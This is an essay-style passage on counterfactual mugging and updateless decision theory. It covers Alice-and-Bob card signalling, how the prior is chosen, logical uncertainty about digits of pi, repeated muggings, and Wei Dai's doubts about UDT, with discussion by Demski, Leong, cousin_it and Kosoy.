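Alice hides a high card in both rows. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents and would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high. The low card corresponds to tails in the mugging and the high card to heads. An updateful Alice shows the low card, and an updateless Alice hides it.

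Bob doesn't need to simulate Alice or know exactly what she will do. Suppose he thinks she would hide a low card with probability c and would always hide a high one. When she shows nothing, he should think the card is high with probability 1/(1 + c), and she loses 1/(1 + c)² dollars. That is $1 if he is sure she would show a low card, about 44 cents if he thinks she is equally likely to show or hide it, and 25 cents if he is sure she would hide it.

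Alice's best play depends on whether his estimate reflects how she herself decides. If he relied only on how people in general play, hiding a low card would cost her money without reducing her loss when she holds a high one, so even an updateless Alice should show it.

Bob has no interest in Alice's decision theory and would lose money if he misjudged her on purpose, so a refuser can't dismiss the game as a reward for irrationality. People also face weaker versions of it. A job applicant who mentions her grades whenever they are good reveals that they aren't good when she leaves them out. If she expects to apply for many jobs, she has an ordinary reason to leave out good grades too, because she can build a reputation for not discussing them. Alice has no such reason, because she plays once and already knows that her card is low. She can still say that showing it is the best thing to do now,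 and that if the card had been high, she would have lost money for being easy to predict.

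## How much knowledge an agent should set aside

In the card game, the deal gives Alice a prior of one half for each card. The agent in the mugging needs a prior too, and choosing the best policy by the prior gives no verdict until we say what the prior is. If the agent's prior probability of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100.

| Prior probability of heads | Value of a policy of paying | What UDT recommends |
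|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
| 1% | $1 | Pay |
| 100/10,100, or about 0.99% | $0 | Either |
| 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

An agent whose prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails refuses to pay under UDT, just as it would under CDT or EDT. A payer and a refuser can therefore both follow UDT and differ only in whether their priors include that fact.

### Where the prior comes from

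In Nesov's story, the agent hears about the coin and the result together, so nothing in the story gives it a prior of one half. As Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), people who apply UDT to the mugging start from a description in which the coin has landed and work back to a prior in which it hasn't. They treat the result as unknown but keep the rest of what the agent knows, including that the predictor is honest.

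An agent that went back to its earliest beliefs couldn't be so selective. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of being born on Earth and a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully elsewhere. Even when the agent knows it is on Earth, under UDT it should refuse the mugging if the lizards' reward is large enough, which with Nesov's amounts means more than $4,950. If the prior gave Lizard World only one chance in a million, the reward would have to be about $4.95 billion, but a broad prior can include lizards who offer that much.

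The lizards resemble No-mega, whom defenders of paying dismissed partly because the predictor had already appeared. A fully updateless agent can't use that reason, because the predictor's appearance is an observation and the agent doesn't update on observations.

Wei Dai replied to Demski that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. Somebody might start out convinced that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai thought reasonable priors would give such gods little weight. Demski answered that an updateful agent can at least lose confidence in the god as evidence comes in, whereas no evidence changes the weight an updateless agent gives the lizards. That seems right, so the case for paying needs a view about which priors are reasonable as well as a rule for using them.

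An updateless agent should still use any information that the predictor holds fixed when working out what the agent would do on tails. Suppose a friend glimpses the coin and reports the result with 99.9% accuracy, and the predictor assumes that the friend would have said the same thing had the coin landed the other way. If the friend says "tails", paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, so the agent should plan to refuse. A policy of paying only when the friend says "heads" averages $4,994.95, compared with $4,950 for always paying.

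If the predictor instead assumes that the friend's report would have changed with the coin, an agent that refuses on hearing "tails" gives up almost all its chance of the $10,000, so the agent should ignore the report. The coin result is the only thing an updateless agent always has to set aside, because the predictor necessarily varies it.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even, which corresponds to tails. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit.

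An agent that can't calculate that far has no reason to favour odd or even, so under its prior a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. Its uncertainty is logical, meaning that it has all the information it needs to settle the question but can't do the calculation.

Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a digit couldn't have been different. His coin was deterministic, so in one sense it couldn't have landed differently either. But someone who hasn't seen how the coin landed can describe a consistent world for each result. With the digit, one of the two descriptions contains a hidden contradiction, so it's harder to say what the predictor computes when the digit is actually odd.

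Nesov suggested that the predictor edits the agent's program, replacing the result of any calculation of whether the digit is odd or even with "even", and then sees whether the edited program pays. A commenter asked how this would work if the bet were about whether 0 is even, and concluded that no objective fact settles what an agent would do if 1 were even. But the question of what a program does when somebody tells it that a digit is even has an objective answer, because anyone can run the program on that input.

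These differences matter if the agent has time to check the digit:

| What the predictor examines when the digit is odd | Best policy by the prior | Average |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that hears "even" and has no way to check | Pay | $4,950 |
| An agent that checks and finds that the digit is odd | Pay only if the check contradicts the predictor | $5,000 |
| An agent whose check the predictor has altered to give "even" | Pay | $4,950 |

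The middle policy wins $10,000 when the digit is odd and keeps the $100 when it is even. Nesov's post grew out of an exchange with someone who recommended updating on one's own calculation for this reason. The advice is good against such a predictor, but that predictor has only found out what the agent does when falsely told that an odd digit is even, rather than what it would do if the digit were even.

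### Whether to disregard a proof

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the commenter cousin_it argued for paying even when the agent can prove that the digit is even. Suppose an AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a program that will face the bet with plenty of computing power, and the AI keeps the winnings. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a program that pays. When the program runs, it may find it as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 that the digit is even, and it still pays.

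An agent that had always found the digit obvious would refuse to pay, even though it knows no more than the program. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), cousin_it proposed that an agent inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't do the calculation. The agent would ignore the digit's value in the mugging but calculate it before taking a straight bet on whether it is odd.

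To get both results, the agent considers two theories: arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of them is inconsistent, so in principle it proves anything, but the agent gives little weight to long proofs. It then chooses the program that does best on average across both. That program calculates the digit and bets accordingly when offered a straight bet, but pays in the mugging.

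This leaves open how ignorant the logical prior should be. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski considers a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. Quick tests can raise or lower the probability that it is prime without proving the answer. The agent should be ignorant enough to accept the gamble but know enough to understand the bet, and Demski found no natural place to draw the line.

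How the predictor chooses its statement also matters. A predictor might say that it would have paid had the second prime number been 4. An agent that pretends not to know which numbers are prime would hand over $100, and a predictor that searched for false statements could collect repeatedly without risk. Demski thought an agent might still pay if the predictor used a process as likely to pick true statements as false ones. A fair prior therefore has to account for how the predictor chose the statement as well as how hard it is for the agent to evaluate.

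Another commenter suggested a simpler rule: agents should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay after seeing a coin land tails but refuse after proving that a digit is even. This rule never discourages an agent from thinking clearly, but the AI in cousin_it's example would still want to write a program that breaks the rule. The commenter accepted this drawback because bets on mathematical facts seemed likely to be rare. That is a sensible reason for a designer to adopt the rule, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do if it faces such a bet.

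Leong tried to avoid choosing a prior. In *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020), he replaces the coin in his own bet with an announcement that the digit is odd or even. As with the coin, paying on both announcements beats refusing on both by $9,900, whatever the digit is. The predictor examines only how the agent responds to announcements, so nobody has to imagine different arithmetic.

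Demski replied that EDT can collect this money too, so an agent can pay here and refuse in the mugging. He preferred to adapt the card game so that a pseudorandom number generator neither player can predict chooses Alice's card. The card then depends on a mathematical fact, but Bob only has to work out Alice's strategy. Leong agreed that this makes the prediction coherent, but he saw no reason for Alice to hide a low card in a single game unless Bob predicts people very well.

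### Refusing for a while, and paying for a while

Demski defended his rule that an agent may refuse only finitely many muggings by comparing it with ordinary learning, in which a sensible Bayesian may hedge for some time before trusting a pattern. With mathematical facts, the agent is also still learning how to reason, so Demski wouldn't call it right or wrong to refuse a mugging on the fifth digit of pi.

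Leong complained that this leaves the single bet undecided, and wanted to ask about one bet offered to an agent that has already learned everything relevant from other people's muggings. Demski answered that an agent learns by generalizing from similar cases, so even a single bet resembles part of a series.

Leong is right that an agent can refuse the first n muggings, for any n, and still satisfy the rule by paying in all the later ones. No single refusal breaks the rule, so we can't use it to show that the agent in Nesov's story is irrational to refuse.

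Demski's 2024 essay describes the opposite problem, an agent that never stops paying. The predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. UDT recommends paying every time because, judged by the prior, each week's bet is as good as the last. After 100 weeks, the agent has spent $10,000 because of a result it has known since the first day.

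Demski therefore considers a principle called Eventual Learning. The agent chooses its policy using a prior that lags behind its evidence, but each fact must eventually enter the prior. The agent then stops paying on the old toss, though it can keep paying on new ones. He doesn't endorse the principle as a requirement of rationality. Whether an agent that followed it would pay in a single mugging would depend on the length of the lag, which the principle doesn't specify.

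An imaginary critic in the essay objects that an agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now. Demski replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. An agent that starts with a broad, ignorant prior can see that it will keep making sacrifices for absurd possibilities, so it probably has reasons to rewrite itself too.

He also tries to justify paying only some of the time, by treating the two branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. Instead of maximizing its average wealth, the agent maximizes its wealth on heads multiplied by its wealth on tails:

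| Number of payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It does best by paying twice. But when the odds are equal, maximizing the product also maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, so a risk-averse updateless agent would also stop after two payments, without bargaining or updating. Demski also admits that the agent in the tails branch gains nothing from this deal and would agree to it only as part of a larger one.

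### Losing a hand

One commenter on the essay asked why the bet needed repeating when a single mugging could have higher stakes. Leong gives such a case, in which someone loses a hand on tails because their life would have been saved on heads. Judged by the prior probabilities, giving up the hand is the better policy for anyone who values their life more than their hand. Most people do, which is why they agree to amputations. Yet keeping the hand is tempting once the coin has landed tails.

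The size of the loss may not be the only reason. In Nesov's bet the prize is 100 times the price, so it can make sense to pay without being convinced by the argument for paying. Leong himself noted that a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong about refusal would be enough. If c is the agent's confidence that the policy's value by the prior is the right guide, paying looks better when 4,950c exceeds 100(1 − c), or when c is above about 2%. (This assumes that we can weigh gains under one theory of choice against losses under another, which is controversial.)

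Suppose the agent values its life as much as three hands. Under the prior, the policy of giving up the hand is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 hand, but after tails it loses 1 hand. The agent should therefore give up the hand only if it is more than 50% confident in the argument. Somebody who is 30% confident would pay the $100 and keep the hand, so different reactions to the two cases needn't be inconsistent, and may show that many people who would pay $100 never found the argument very convincing.

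A refuser's reluctance to give up the hand reflects a judgement about what they have reason to do, rather than a lack of motivation. Someone who lacked only the motivation, like a person who puts off an operation they know they need, would think that keeping the hand was a mistake. A refuser doesn't think so, because the hand would be gone for good and nobody's life would be saved. This judgement counts against paying if intuitions about cases count at all. Meacham supports his cohesive theory with intuitions of this kind, so anyone who argues as he does has to take this one into account.

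The intuition in favour of paying may have a similar explanation. Demski suggested that ordinary ideas of duty, honour and consistency partly serve the same function as updateless reasoning. If so, people may feel drawn to pay because keeping faith usually benefits them in dealings with others, and that feeling could carry over to a bet where it doesn't help them. The hand case is therefore some evidence against paying, but weaker than it first seems.

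### Wei Dai's doubts

In 2023, Dai, whose 2009 post started the work on UDT, wrote that he was no longer sure the theory was on the right track. He listed seven problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. Several concern mathematical facts. One is how to define what would follow if a calculation came out differently, and another is how people who can't read their own source code could reason about logical links between their choices and others'.

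One problem is that self-centred values (which philosophers call indexical, because they depend on who or where the agent is) aren't reflectively consistent. Suppose somebody is about to copy you, and each copy will choose between taking $10 for itself and giving the other copy $100. Beforehand, you want both copies to give, since you will then have $100 whichever you turn out to be. Afterwards, each selfish copy would rather take the $10. So you would want to change your values before the copying.

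UDT avoids this by giving the agent fixed preferences over whole histories of the world. The agent may value one copy more than another, but it can't start to favour a copy on discovering that it is that copy. Dai objected that people do seem to have self-centred values, and that UDT assumes these away without explaining what people should do about them. In the mugging, an agent that cares only about the branch it turns out to be in has values of this kind, which shift with what it observes. Reflective consistency counts against those values, but UDT offers no guidance to an agent that already has them.

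Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that it always makes sense to commit yourself to caring about your copies. She considered failing to do so irrational, much like hyperbolic discounting, and thought a rational agent would settle the conflict by negotiating between its different selves. That is a good answer for an agent that has time to commit, but the agent in Nesov's story doesn't. Someone else asked whether other values do any better, since updateful agents have reasons to rewrite themselves anyway. The mugging gives an updateful agent such a reason even when it cares only about money.

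Dai has also considered agents that care somewhat less about worlds in which they don't exist. If the prize were only $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, for an average gain of 50 cents. An agent that gave the heads branch 2% less weight would refuse, because 0.98 × $101 is less than the $100 payment. With Nesov's $10,000 prize, both agents would pay.

Another of Dai's problems challenges the claim that agents would want to become updateless. Imagine a population of 99% UDT agents and 1% CDT agents, paired at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma in which nobody can tell who follows which theory. Two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The UDT agents cooperate because they are probably playing each other, and they average $2.97. The CDT agents defect and average $4.96, so they don't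 want to switch.

In reply, cousin_it argued that any small group that looks after its own members will do well against a larger group that does the same. Dai pointed out that a few UDT agents among many CDT agents would gain nothing, so the result must depend on the agents' decision theories as well as the group sizes. Another commenter thought the CDT agents benefit simply because others wrongly believe their choices are linked. If that is right, the example does little to support refusing in the mugging, where the predictor models each agent individually and won't mistake a refuser for a payer.

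Kosoy thought that her research had made progress on all seven problems and supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai was sceptical and continued to call most of the problems wide open. In a 2025 discussion that returned to the digit of pi, one commenter thought an agent should obviously pay if the predictor edits the agent's knowledge of the digit and everything that follows from that knowledge. Someone else asked for a procedure that would do this to an arbitrary mind, and suggested trying it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They suspected that there was more than one way to make the edit, and that the right answer would then depend on which one the predictor used. The coin version avoids this difficulty, because imagining the coin landing the other way doesn't require changing arithmetic.
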